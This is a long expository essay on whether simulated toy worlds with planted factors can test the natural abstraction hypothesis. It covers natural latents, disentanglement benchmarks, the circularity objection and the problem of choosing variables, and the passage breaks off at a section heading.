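# Can Toy Worlds Built by Humans Test Whether Abstractions Are Natural?

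## What the hypothesis claims and how a simulated world is meant to test it

The natural abstraction hypothesis claims that most physical systems have short summaries that keep whatever matters to the rest of the world, and that many different minds, human or artificial, would come to use roughly the same summaries. The standard example is a gear. It consists of an enormous number of atoms, but anyone who wants to predict the rest of the gearbox needs only one number, the gear's angle of rotation. Such a summary is a natural abstraction if a wide variety of learners would come to use it because of the system's structure rather than their own traits.

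The hypothesis comes from research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. People's wishes are about things like trees, cars and other people, not arrangements of particles. If the concepts of such things are natural, an AI system that learns about the world will probably have them too, and people can state their wishes in terms the system already uses.

One way to test the hypothesis is to build a toy world, a small artificial system whose generating process the experimenter knows, and train a learner (usually a neural network) on observations from it. The experimenter then looks inside the learner to see which summaries it has formed. Knowing the right answer in advance makes it possible to check the result, though critics reply that this method can only recover the concepts the builder put in.

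### Three claims and three experiments

John Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, split the hypothesis into three claims and paired each with a type of experiment.

1. Abstractability: for most physical systems, the information relevant "far away" fits into a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself. The experiment is to run a reasonably detailed low-level simulation of something realistic and check whether the information that reaches distant parts is low-dimensional.
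2. Human-compatibility: these summaries are the abstractions people use in everyday thought and language. The experiment uses the same sort of simulation, but the check is whether a person would recognise the summaries that come out.
3. Convergence: a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries. The experiment is to train a predictor or an agent on "a simulated environment with known abstractions" and look for those abstractions inside it.

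All three experiments involve a simulation, but only the convergence experiment uses one whose correct abstractions are known. Wentworth treated abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical claims that ultimately have to be tested in the real world. He thought of convergence as closer to mathematics, where theorems would ideally settle the question and experiments would help find which theorems to prove. So when a network finds the known abstractions in a toy world, the result bears on convergence, but it isn't evidence that the real world abstracts well, because the experiment only examined a simulation.

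Wentworth did not plan to start with realistic simulations, partly because they are very hard to analyse. *Natural Abstractions* (Lang, Chan and Jenner, 2023), a long review of his work, repeats his example of a chair made of little patches of wood. A full table of how the patches in one part depend on the patches in another needs a number of entries that grows exponentially with the number of patches. With ten states per patch and fifty patches, that is 10^50 entries. Wentworth therefore planned to find workable algorithms for computing abstractions first, then to train various learners on the same simulated systems and see which abstractions they learned. The eventual goal was an "abstraction thermometer", a tool that finds the abstractions in any environment. The final test would be to apply it to the real world and check whether the abstractions it found matched human concepts.

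A year later, *The Pragmascope Idea* described the instrument more specifically, as a program that takes in a trained network, and perhaps its environment, and returns the network's summaries in a standard format so that an experimenter can compare two networks. It also weakened the convergence claim, requiring learners to converge only on *subsets* of the summaries, so a network that lacks some abstraction is not automatically a counterexample.

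Lang, Chan and Jenner complained that almost two years after the announcement there had been no major empirical tests. In *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth described two lines of work, neither of which depends on a variable that somebody planted. One studies physical systems, such as a gas in a box, to find out what makes certain summaries fit them. The other would train networks of different designs on real-world data, preferably images or video, and look for convergence in what they represent.

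### What makes a variable a natural latent

The word "summary" is too vague to determine whether a test has been passed. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a definition using latent variables, the unobserved quantities that a model uses to explain what it does observe. In a system with two parts, X₁ and X₂, a latent variable Λ is a natural latent over those parts if it meets two conditions.

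Mediation: once the value of Λ is known, the parts are independent of each other.

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy: either part alone is enough to work out Λ.

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Real systems meet these conditions only approximately. The relaxed form of redundancy is H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε, where H is entropy, the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after seeing one part. For mediation, ε bounds the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true joint distribution and one that factors as above. (The divergence measures how badly one distribution stands in for another.)

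*Natural Latents: The Concepts* illustrates the conditions with a drawing game. Alice draws random green and purple lines, then copies only the green ones onto a sheet for Bob, who adds random purple lines of his own. A natural latent Λ has to contain everything the parts share and nothing else, so for the two finished pictures it is the set of green lines. This set satisfies redundancy because anyone can read it off either picture, and mediation because, once it is known, Alice's purple lines don't help in guessing Bob's. Alice's whole picture would satisfy mediation but not redundancy, since nobody can recover her purple lines from Bob's sheet. A single green line can be read off either picture, but it fails mediation because the pictures also share the other green lines.

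A theorem connects the definition to convergence. Suppose Λ is a natural latent, and another mind explains the same two parts with its own variable M, which also makes them independent. Then M determines Λ, because M must contain whatever the parts have in common, and that includes Λ, which can be read from either part alone. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. The other mind could use X₁ itself or X₂ itself as its M, so a variable that is a function of *every* possible M must be a function of each part alone, which is the redundancy condition.

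This result holds only for minds that already predict the two parts correctly and already have some internal variable that separates them. It does not show that training turns a neural network into such a mind. Wentworth and Lorell have only an intuitive argument for that, which is that a predictor with limited bandwidth should tend towards the smallest variable that separates the parts, and this is the natural latent. Lang, Chan and Jenner pointed out in 2023 that no theorem yet showed that learners are driven to shared abstractions, and experiments with learners can add evidence on this question. Natural latents also do not always exist, and whether one exists depends on how someone has divided the system into parts.

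### A coin in two batches

An example shows how strong the conditions are. Suppose one coin lands heads with probability 0.3 and another with probability 0.7. Someone picks one of them at random and flips it 200 times. Let Λ be the chosen coin's bias, X₁ the first 100 flips, and X₂ the last 100.

Start with redundancy. If a batch contains h heads, the odds in favour of the 0.7 coin are

(0.7/0.3)^h · (0.3/0.7)^(100−h) = (7/3)^(2h−100).

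A typical batch from the 0.7 coin has 70 heads, which gives odds of (7/3)^40, or about 500 trillion to one, in favor of that coin. Even a rare batch with 55 heads gives odds of nearly 4,800 to one. Only results very close to 50 heads leave much doubt, and they seldom occur. An observer who guesses the coin from the majority of flips, and breaks ties at random, is wrong about once in 64,000 batches. One batch reduces the uncertainty about the bias from 1 bit to an average of about 0.00006 bits.

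Mediation holds exactly, because the batches are independent once the bias is known. Someone who does not know the bias should expect 50 heads in the second batch before seeing anything, and 70 after seeing 68 heads in the first. Someone who knows that the coin is the 0.7 one should expect 70 whether the first batch had 62 heads or 78. The bias is therefore a natural latent to a very good approximation. The theorem's error bound is the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, here about 0.00013 bits, so any other variable that makes the batches independent must determine the bias almost perfectly.

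If each batch contains only one flip of the same coin, one head moves the odds only to 7 to 3, and about 0.88 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty remains. Mediation still holds, but redundancy fails badly, so the bias is no longer a natural latent over the parts.

In Wentworth and Lorell's own example, a coin can have any bias between 0 and 1, all equally likely, and each batch has 1,000 flips. A batch determines the bias only to within about 0.03, so the exact bias is not redundant. A coarser variable, whether heads or tails came up more often, is nearly redundant. One batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the other, and almost all of that uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair.

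### The parts of a toy-world test

A test of this kind has four parts, and a result can depend on any of them. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, describes a useful example in *The World Inside Neural Networks*. It is a small model trained on images and actions from "mountain car", a standard exercise in which a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill.

The generating process is the set of rules that produces the world's states, in this case the physics that updates the car's position and velocity. The observation channel maps those states to what the learner sees, which here is a picture. A single picture shows where the car is but not how fast it is going. The learner is the model. The score is the stated measure of recovery, meaning how well the learner's internal variables match a target such as velocity.

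A fair test needs learners that observe the simulated world in the same way. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay critical of the hypothesis, compares only systems that meet the same environment "through the same observation apparatus", and uses a 6 by 6 grid of black or white pixels as its example. If one learner saw every pixel and another saw only the number of black pixels in each row, they would probably form different summaries. That disagreement would come from the difference in what they observed, so it wouldn't show whether abstractions are natural.

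The choice of score matters just as much. Lang, Chan and Jenner note that information-theoretic measures don't depend on how a system encodes information. Their extreme example is a one-way permutation, a scrambling that is easy to compute but practically impossible to undo. A learner that stored a variable in this scrambled form would still hold all the information about it, so it would do perfectly on a score based on shared information but fail one based on whether a simple readout can extract the variable.

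Toy worlds also differ in what the builder specifies. In some, the generating process contains designated factors, which are high-level variables such as an object's colour. A blueprint might specify each object's colour, shape and position before the pixels are drawn. *Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2023) reports an experiment in which small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, learned to fill in the hidden parts of scenes generated from a simple blueprint. They developed internal representations that encode all the semantic features of the dataset. This is full recovery, but it is weaker evidence of convergence because every learner was a transformer.

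In a rule-only world, the builder specifies low-level rules and no high-level variable. Wentworth's 2021 post gives the example of balls bouncing without friction in a closed box. The program tracks positions and velocities and handles collisions. Each collision magnifies any small uncertainty about the balls, so after a while the only facts about the starting state that help with prediction are the quantities the motion conserves, which are the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box. The builder sets the number and the volume directly. The energy need not appear in the code, but it is the natural latent between an early state and a much later one, because it can be calculated from either state and the two are otherwise close to independent. An observer can still miss the energy if the observations leave out velocity. A single frame that shows only positions carries no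 information about the energy, whereas two frames in quick succession do.

### Recovery, existence and human use

It is easy to run one of these experiments and come away believing that it answered three questions, when it answered one.

Whether a learner recovers a planted variable depends on the learner and its training. Suppose a scene contains a small lamp that lights exactly one pixel and varies independently of everything else. A network trained to reproduce the whole image must record the lamp's brightness, so the experimenter will find it in the network. But no other pixel carries information about the brightness, so it is not a natural latent over the pixels.

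Whether a system has natural latents depends on the joint distribution of its parts, so an experimenter can in principle find out without training anything. The energy of the balls, for example, is a natural latent between distant times whether or not a network is trained on them. A network trained to predict the next instant might well not represent energy, because exact positions and velocities are more useful over such a short span. That failure would be due to the training task and would not be evidence that energy isn't a natural latent.

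The mathematics does not establish whether the summaries are the concepts humans use. Lang, Chan and Jenner give the example of a gear with a rotational velocity and a temperature. Many separate patches of the gear reveal both quantities, so they also reveal any weighted sum of the two. The sum is as redundant as the two quantities, but nobody has a concept for it. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Callum McDougall, 2021) describes John Maxwell's distinction between two versions of the hypothesis. On the "unique" version, there is one definitive set of abstractions, on which humans and AI systems converge. On the "useful" version, there is a limited number of good abstractions, and different minds may use different ones. McDougall mentions image classifiers that rely on texture where people rely on shape, and Polynesian sailors whose navigational concepts modern sailors find hard to follow.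 Both cases count against the unique version but are compatible with the useful one.

A direct test of human-compatibility would need evidence about people, and none of the four parts of a toy-world test provides any. This gap is easy to miss in a world with designated factors, because the builder is a person and chose factors that people have words for.

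## The circularity argument, premise by premise

When a network trained on a toy world has internal variables for colour, shape and position, a sceptic can reply that the experimenter only got back what the builder put in. The steps of this objection are as follows.

1. The builder takes the designated factors from human concepts.
2. The generating process makes those factors the cheapest summary of the data, meaning the shortest description from which a learner can reproduce or predict the observations.
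3. A competent learner finds the cheapest summary.
4. So a competent learner will probably recover the factors whether or not nature contains such abstractions.
5. So recovery is no evidence that the abstractions are natural.

The step to 4 doesn't need the claim about human concepts, because a learner would have the same reason to recover a planted factor that nobody has a word for. The claim matters because it explains why people read too much into the result. Nobody would mistake the recovery of an arbitrary planted quantity for a discovery about nature, but the recovery of colour is easier to mistake for one because people also use that concept outside the experiment.

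People may have got the concept of colour from nature, in which case a builder who plants colour is planting something natural. But the experiment was supposed to establish this, so one can't assume it in reply to the circularity argument.

Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, make a similar complaint about causal representation learning, a field that tries to recover the underlying causes of a system from images or sensor readings. They write that researchers in the field mostly evaluate new methods on synthetic data generated according to the methods' own assumptions. They grant that this helps validate the theory, but think it gives little insight into real-world problems.

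### Where the builder's choices enter

The builder's choices enter at four places: the list of factors, their joint distribution, the observation channel and the score.

The list can be a choice even when it looks like a plain fact about the world. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a current flowing through a resistor. An experimenter can measure temperature, resistance, current and voltage separately, but only two of them can vary freely. Resistance follows from temperature, R = R₀(1 + α(T − T₀)), and voltage follows from current and resistance, V = IR. A learner that recovered only temperature and current would capture the whole state of the circuit but only half of a four-item list. The appropriate list depends on the task, and nobody can determine it from the learner's representation.

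The builder also decides how often each combination of factors occurs. Standard image benchmarks draw every factor independently. Small objects are then red as often as large ones, so a learner has to track size and colour separately. If the builder had made every large object red and every small one blue, a single variable would have captured both. Factors in measured data are often correlated, so drawing them independently is not a neutral default.

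Even when the builder draws the factors independently, the program that turns them into pictures can make one factor's effect on the image depend on another's value. *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology* (Gupta, Gao and Tolooshams, 2026) works this out for a coloured object on a black background. A change of hue alters every pixel the object covers, so its effect on the image grows with the square root of the object's area, and therefore in proportion to its width. A change of size alters only a thin band at the edge, so its effect grows with the square root of the perimeter. If the object becomes four times as wide, a step in hue has four times the effect, but a step in size has only twice the effect. This relation comes from the drawing program, not from the builder's table of factors, and measurements on rendered images were close to the prediction.

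Finally, the builder decides what counts as recovery. A common score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each factor with one internal variable to make the correlations as high as possible, then averages them. Joshi and colleagues tested it on encodings they had built by hand, so any wrong score had to come from the measure itself. Pure noise scored 0.83 out of 1 when there were only two samples per internal variable, because with so few samples some variables correlate with the factors by chance. An encoding that kept only one of ten factors got a perfect score, because MCC counts only the matched pairs.

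Researchers have been open about building experiments this way. *The Consciousness Prior* (Bengio, 2017) proposed a new training objective and recommended starting with toy experiments. Bengio wrote that they are quick to run and that the learned representations are easy to analyse because "we already have a preconceived idea" of which concepts the learner should separate. He also advised leaving language out of the input at first, to make sure that any success was due to the training method alone. This stops human concepts from reaching the learner through language, but they can still reach it through the choice of toy problem. That hardly matters for Bengio's purpose, since he wanted to compare training methods and a known answer makes the comparison easier, but it does matter when someone uses the same experiment as evidence about nature.

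### How far one result should move a belief

The conclusion that recovery is *no* evidence is slightly too strong. It would follow only if recovery were exactly as likely when the hypothesis is false as when it is true. Let H be the claim that the planted concepts are natural abstractions in the real world, and suppose someone gives it a probability of 0.5 before the experiment. Suppose also that recovery has probability 0.9 if H is true and 0.85 if H is false. These numbers are invented, but they are close together for the reason the sceptic gives: the builder has made recovery likely either way. Bayes' rule then gives

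P(H | recovery) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.5) ≈ 0.51

P(H | failure) = (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.40

The success is weak evidence for H because everyone should have expected it whether or not H is true. It is only 1.06 times as likely if H is true as if H is false. The failure is stronger evidence against H because it is 1.5 times as likely if H is false as if H is true. About seven successes would offset one failure, and 39 independent successes would raise the probability of H from 0.5 to 0.9. Benchmarks that share a drawing program and a score aren't independent, so in practice even 39 would not be enough.

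Gamella and colleagues write of their own benchmark that "only a negative result is truly informative". They reason that a method that fails on a simple, tightly controlled system will probably fail on harder ones, but one that succeeds may still fail elsewhere.

However, a failure may only mean that the learner was bad. Suppose there is an even chance that the network is too small or badly trained, and that such a network fails whether or not H is true. Recovery now has probability 0.45 if H is true and 0.425 if H is false, so failure has probability 0.55 or 0.575. A failure then lowers the probability of H from 0.5 to only 0.49, a smaller change than a success would produce.

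To learn anything more from a failure, the experimenter needs separate evidence that the learner was competent and that the observations contained the factor. Gamella and colleagues checked the observations by training an ordinary model with the correct answers supplied. It reliably read the factors off images it had not seen, so missing information could not explain why other methods failed to find those factors unaided. To check competence, an experimenter could show that the same learner recovers a different factor of similar difficulty in the same world.

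A reviewer of *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* asked what would count as success or failure in the proposed tests. A good answer would state, before the experiment, how likely recovery is if the hypothesis is true and how likely if it is false. If the experimenter can't make those two probabilities differ by much, the experiment is a poor test of naturalness, however well the network does.

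### Does a competent learner find the planted factors?

The figure of 0.85 depends on the premise that a competent learner finds the most efficient summary, and that the planted factors are that summary. Researchers studying disentanglement have tested this for years, although with other aims. In a disentangled representation, each internal variable tracks one factor and ignores the rest. The usual test data are synthetic image datasets such as dSprites, in which a simple white shape varies in form, size, orientation and position, and Shapes3D, which varies similar factors in coloured three-dimensional scenes.

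Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that such data cannot single out the planted factors without further assumptions. Any two or more independent factors with a continuous distribution can be mixed reversibly, in infinitely many ways, into new variables that each depend on every original factor and together have the same joint distribution as the originals.

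The simplest case has two factors, size (z₁) and brightness (z₂), each measured in standard deviations from its average and each following a bell curve. Define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

These mixtures are also independent, and each follows the same bell curve. A shape that is one standard deviation above average in both size and brightness has u₁ ≈ 1.41 and u₂ = 0. A second builder could draw u₁ and u₂ at random, convert them back into size and brightness, and render the picture. This would produce exactly the same distribution of images as the first builder's method. A learner that sees only the images can't tell which builder made them, so it can't know whether to store size and brightness or the two mixtures. The theorem extends this to factors that don't follow a bell curve.

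So the premise that the factors are the most compact summary is true of size and brightness as a pair but not of each one separately, because the mixtures are just as few and just as complete. To choose between the factors and the mixtures, the learner needs an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some solutions over others, that suits the data. Locatello and colleagues add that this doesn't make disentanglement impossible in practice, since real generating processes may have structure that a suitable bias can exploit.

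They then trained more than 12,000 models, one for each combination of six existing methods, six strengths of the penalty that each method adds during training, seven datasets and 50 random seeds, and scored every model on six measures of disentanglement. On average, the choice of method explained 37 percent of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 percent. The remaining 41 percent came from the random seed, which often made enough difference for a model with a bad setting to outscore one with a good setting.

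They also found no way to pick out the good runs without the answer key. Quantities an experimenter can compute without it, such as how accurately the network rebuilds the images, showed no clear relation to disentanglement. Settings that did best on one dataset did at least as well as a random choice on another only 59.3 percent of the time, even when both were scored with the same measure. Their longer account, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that the measures don't always agree on what counts as disentangled.

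This counts against the premise that a competent learner finds the factors, but it gives the hypothesis, H, little support. An experimenter who needs the builder's list to recognise a good run also uses the list to choose which runs to report. Suppose one run recovers the factors with probability 0.10 if H is true and 0.05 if H is false. A success in a single run doubles the odds of H. But an experimenter who trains 50 networks and reports the best has a 99.5 percent chance of at least one success if H is true and a 92.3 percent chance if it is false, so the reported success raises the odds by only 8 percent.

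### What the successes depended on

Some networks did separate the factors, and the theorem implies that something must have broken the tie. All six methods in the study were variants of the variational autoencoder (VAE). An autoencoder pairs an encoder network, which compresses an image into a few numbers, with a decoder network, which rebuilds the image from them. In a VAE, training also adds random noise to those numbers and penalizes the network for keeping the noise low. The network therefore does best to keep the noise low only in the numbers that matter most for rebuilding the image. The β-VAE, a popular variant, multiplies the penalty by a constant β.

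In the standard design, the noise on each number is independent of the noise on the others. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, showed that this detail breaks the tie. They assumed that engineers had introduced it for computational convenience, which is the accident in the title. In one of their examples, a decoder turns two internal numbers, x and y, into three outputs: 4x + y, −3x + y and 5x − y. Noise with variances σₓ² and σᵧ² then causes an expected squared error of

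50σₓ² + 3σᵧ².

Suppose the penalty fixes the product of the two variances at 1. The best split between them gives an error of about 24.5. If the encoder stores two equal mixtures of x and y, the error becomes 30.5σₓ² + 22.5σᵧ², where σₓ² and σᵧ² are now the variances of the mixtures, and the best split gives about 52.4. Both versions contain the same information, but the mixed one has more than twice the error. Training therefore favours a code in which one number has a large effect on the image and the other a small one. Principal component analysis (PCA), an old statistical technique that finds the directions in which data vary most, produces much the same code.

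To check this, Rolínek and colleagues allowed the noise on different internal numbers to be correlated, without changing the data. The disentanglement score on dSprites fell from 0.33 to 0.12. A plain autoencoder, which has no such noise, scored 0.09.

A preference of this kind helps only if the planted factors line up with the directions it favours, and that depends on how the builder's program draws the pictures. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, tested this by changing the pictures slightly. They trained a β-VAE several times on the same data and kept the run that separated the factors best and the run that mixed them most. Then they trained another network to add a faint pattern to every image that made the mixed code better for rebuilding the images and the separated code worse. The factors and their distribution stayed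 the same. As a control, they added random noise of the same maximum strength.

They scored the results with the mutual information gap. For each factor, it measures how much more the most informative internal variable reveals about the factor than the second most informative one does. A perfect score is 1. The figures are averages over ten seeds.

| Method | dSprites, original | dSprites, altered | dSprites, noise | Shapes3D, original | Shapes3D, altered | Shapes3D, noise |
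|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| SlowVAE | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

FactorVAE adds a term that encourages the internal variables to be independent, and SlowVAE adds an assumption about how factors change over time. PCL (permutation contrastive learning) also relies on changes over time but isn't a VAE. On Shapes3D, the faint pattern destroyed most of the VAEs' success, while random noise of the same strength did no harm. The result is less clear on dSprites, because noise alone lowered the β-VAE's score considerably and hurt FactorVAE more than the pattern did.

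The builder's list of factors was therefore not enough to produce recovery, even with methods designed to recover it. A small change in the observation channel prevented recovery. PCL kept its scores, but Zietlow and colleagues had aimed the pattern at VAEs, so this does not show that PCL would keep them under a pattern aimed at PCL.

The circularity argument needs a correction. A competent learner finds the planted factors when its own preferences happen to fit the way the builder drew them, not simply because they are there. This doesn't rescue the experiments, because recovery then shows that an engineering shortcut fits a drawing program well, which is no more evidence about nature than before. Zietlow and colleagues left open whether real-world data have the same convenient structure. If they do, the VAE's preference would reflect something about the world, but only work on real data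 could show that.

### What work in 2025 and 2026 has found

The old benchmarks are still in use. *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (2025) calls Shapes3D widely used and tests a new method on it. It also tests the method on synthetic data whose factors have sudden breaks in their distribution, placed so that a viewer can check whether they reappear in the right position. The breaks did reappear there, with an MCC of 94.1 out of 100. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) lists as a limitation that it assumes the target factors are known in advance, and says most earlier approaches do too. The sceptic's description of the practice is therefore fair.

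A newer result better supports the premise that learners can find the factors. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) report state-of-the-art disentanglement on synthetic benchmarks with a plain autoencoder, the kind of network that had scored only 0.09 on dSprites in 2018. After training, they apply independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions in the representation. This recovers the true factors only under additional assumptions about the generating process. Benchmark builders deliberately make the factors independent, so the result is useful engineering but also illustrates the circularity.

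Other recent results suggest that 0.85 is too high for a typical learner. Gamella and colleagues built a simple optical experiment and a simulation of it, and most of the methods they tried failed even on the simulation. One method did well on the simulation but failed on images from the real camera.

A model can also score well on average and still fail on particular factors. Gupta and colleagues trained a β-VAE on dSprites and got high overall scores, but when they tested orientation and size as a pair, they found only one active internal variable for the two. On their own images, changing the β-VAE variable most closely tied to hue moved any given starting image through only part of the colour circle. A normalised measure of how much information one internal variable carries about hue was 0.67 for the β-VAE and 0.89 for their own method, FactoMap. For size, the β-VAE scored higher, at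 0.87 against 0.78.

Much of FactoMap's improvement on hue came from giving it a more accurate description of how the toy world was built. FactoMap arranges what it learns on a grid whose shape the experimenter supplies. The best shape was a cone, on which hue runs in a circle that widens as the object grows. A cylinder and a flat grid did worse. Users don't give the method the value of any factor, but they have to know in advance that there are two factors, that one is circular, and how strongly each affects the image.

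### The defence from convergence

One reply to all this is that Wentworth's plan used planted abstractions only to test convergence, meaning whether different learners agree when they learn from the same world. For that test, it doesn't matter that a person chose what the world contains.

The reply is right about the logic, and the numbers can also be better. If learners generally don't converge, the probability that several very different learners all recover the same factors is much lower than 0.85. If we set it at 0.5 and keep 0.9 for the case where learners do converge, a success raises the probability of convergence from 0.5 to 0.64, which is enough to justify an experiment.

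Very few of the experiments above would qualify, though. The learners have to be different, but Locatello and colleagues' 12,000 models were all VAEs with the same network architecture and the same kind of independent noise. If all of them had recovered the factors, the shared noise could have been the reason.

The world must also allow learners to settle on different summaries. A builder can draw the pictures so that every learner in the test finds one summary far easier to learn than any other. The learners will then almost certainly agree, but their agreement gives little reason to expect the same in a world that offers several good summaries. The planted factor also has to be a natural latent, or the theory makes no prediction about it. The lamp that lights a single pixel is not a natural latent, so even if a hundred different networks all recorded its brightness, that would not be evidence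 for natural abstractions.

Disentanglement scores measure whether a network stores each variable separately, but the two conditions for a natural latent concern only information. If size and brightness together form a natural latent, so do the two mixtures of them, because either pair can be computed from the other. A network that stores the mixtures gets a poor disentanglement score but may still have found the natural latent. The large share of variance due to random seeds therefore shows that networks differing only in their seed often disagree about the individual variables. It isn't strong evidence against convergence, because the scores don't measure whether the networks disagree about the summary as a whole.

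Nelson and colleagues separate the two issues into statistical identifiability (roughly, whether the same kind of model arrives at the same representation each time) and structural identifiability (whether that representation matches the factors behind the data). They prove an approximate version of the first for a broad class of models, and need extra assumptions about the generating process only for the second. Their result covers models of the same kind, not the wide variety of minds in the hypothesis, but it suggests that an experiment on convergence may not need planted factors, because an experimenter can compare networks with one another without knowing which factors the builder intended.

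## How the choice of low-level variables shapes the answer

A builder who plants no factors still has to choose variables to describe the world's state. In *Natural Abstractions*, Lang, Chan and Jenner object that this choice can determine which abstractions exist. Each definition they review requires a list of low-level variables. One defines an abstraction as the information that survives repeatedly redrawing one variable at a time, given the values of the others. Another defines it as the smallest variable that makes all the listed ones independent. A third defines it as the information that reaches the far end of a chain of variables. The two conditions in the 2025 definition of a natural latent likewise concern parts X₁ and X₂ that somebody has already separated.

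This would do little harm if every reasonable list gave the same answer, but a simple example with two particles shows that it doesn't.

### Two particles, two descriptions

In the example, two particles are either both at positive positions or both at negative ones. To put numbers on it, let the positions be

x₁ = s + e₁ and x₂ = s + e₂.

The side s is +10 or −10 with equal probability, and e₁ and e₂ are independent noise, each following a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The sign of either position reveals the side, with less than a 1 in 10²³ chance of error. The two positions therefore share almost exactly one bit of information. They are independent once the side is known, so s is a natural latent over them.

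Physicists often describe such a pair by its centre of mass and its separation instead. For particles of equal mass these are

m = (x₁ + x₂)/2 = s + (e₁ + e₂)/2 and d = x₂ − x₁ = e₂ − e₁.

If the particles are at 10.8 and 9.4, then m = 10.1 and d = −1.4. These can be converted back into the two positions, so no information is lost. But s cancels out of d, so the separation doesn't depend on the side. The covariance of m and d is half the difference between the two noise variances, which is zero here. For bell-curve noise, that makes m and d independent. A variable that can be read from each of two independent quantities has to be a constant, so the only natural latent over m and d is trivial.

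The information shared by m and d is exactly zero only because the noise terms have equal standard deviations. If e₂ had a standard deviation of 2, m and d would share about 0.32 bits, but that information would be about the noise, and d would still carry no information about s.

The change also matters when a network is trained to predict one variable from the other. With positions, a network that ignores its input has an expected squared error of 101, and one that infers the side gets this down to about 1. With centre and separation, no network can predict d from m with an expected squared error below 2, so representing the side doesn't help with this task. A network trained to reproduce the whole state might still represent the side, because m clusters around two values that are far apart.

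A builder who instead draws a centre and a separation independently, then converts them into positions, also creates a shared bit between the positions.

Lang, Chan and Jenner mention two even simpler changes: adding copies of variables and merging several variables into one. In the earlier example, a lamp lit a single pixel, and its brightness was not a natural latent over the pixels. If the drawing program doubles the width of the image, the lamp fills two identical pixels, and its brightness is a natural latent over that pair. Merging has the opposite effect. If someone puts the whole state into X₁ and leaves X₂ empty, only a constant can be read from both.

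So the hypothesis needs a principled way to say which divisions of the system count when deciding whether a variable is natural. Requiring the variable to be a natural latent under *some* division is too weak a test, because copying makes it too easy to pass, while merging makes it impossible for a variable to be a natural latent under *every* division.

### Grue and the problem of variable choice

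Philosophers have argued about a related puzzle since Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), which introduced the word "grue". In one common version, a thing is grue if it is green and someone has observed it, or if it is blue and nobody has. Every observed emerald is green, and therefore also grue. If people simply generalise from observed cases, the same evidence supports both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the second claim implies that unobserved emeralds are blue.

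Goodman argued that whether the definition of a word like "grue" has to mention observation depends on the starting vocabulary. A thing is "grue" if it is observed and green, or unobserved and blue, and "bleen" if it is observed and blue, or unobserved and green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "observed and grue, or unobserved and bleen". Goodman preferred the words that people have a record of using in successful predictions. On that account, the preference for "green" comes from the history of a language, which gives no reason to expect a mind with another history to share it.

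*Gruesome Counterfactuals* (Warren 2021) describes a popular alternative, which is that an observed green emerald would still have been green if nobody had observed it, but would not have been grue. This seems right, but it relies on knowing that looking at an emerald doesn't change its colour. A person who held grueness fixed while imagining the emerald unobserved would imagine a blue stone. We can rule that out because we know how emeralds and light work, and the choice of words alone would not be enough.

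Grue and green lead to different predictions about unobserved emeralds. The two descriptions of the particles agree on every prediction, so no further observation could favour one over the other. A closer match comes from research on causal inference. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, considers two particles whose positions, P₁ and P₂, are independent, have variance 1 and stay the same over time. He redescribes them with

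C = 2P₁ + P₂ and D = P₁ + 2P₂.

C and D each have a variance of 5 and a covariance of 4, so their correlation is 0.8 and they share about 0.74 bits of information. Neither causes the other, and the system contains no hidden common cause. An investigator who took C and D to be the basic variables would see the correlation and might well look for a cause that doesn't exist. The investigator couldn't detect the mistake from the laws of motion, because C and D also keep their values over time.

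In *Green and Grue Causal Variables*, Eberhardt (2016) takes this result to suggest that there is no "correct" set of causal variables. He extends it to linear structural equation models, a standard framework in which each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise, and finds that the problem is quite general there. Spirtes concludes, more practically, that causal inference becomes much harder with the "wrong" variables. A simple causal diagram can turn into one with loops and unexplained correlations, and he knew of no method that could reliably infer a diagram with both.

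Preferring variables that are independent of each other doesn't settle which parts the hypothesis should use, because a natural latent is only interesting when the parts have something in common. In Spirtes's example, by this rule we would choose the two positions over C and D. But in the example with the shared side, we would choose centre and separation over the positions, and the natural latent disappears under that description.

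Jim Woodward argued in 2016 that some choices of variables really are better than others. The choice depends on a goal, such as causal explanation, but he thinks that once someone has specified the goal, the nature of the system determines which variables serve it. *A model based approach to the problem of variable choice* instead justifies choices by the limits of the available measurements, data and modelling techniques. This difference matters for natural abstractions because, if Woodward is right, different minds with the same goal should tend towards the same variables. A mind with different instruments may well settle on other variables if the choice depends on what is available.

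### Does physical locality pick out the variables?

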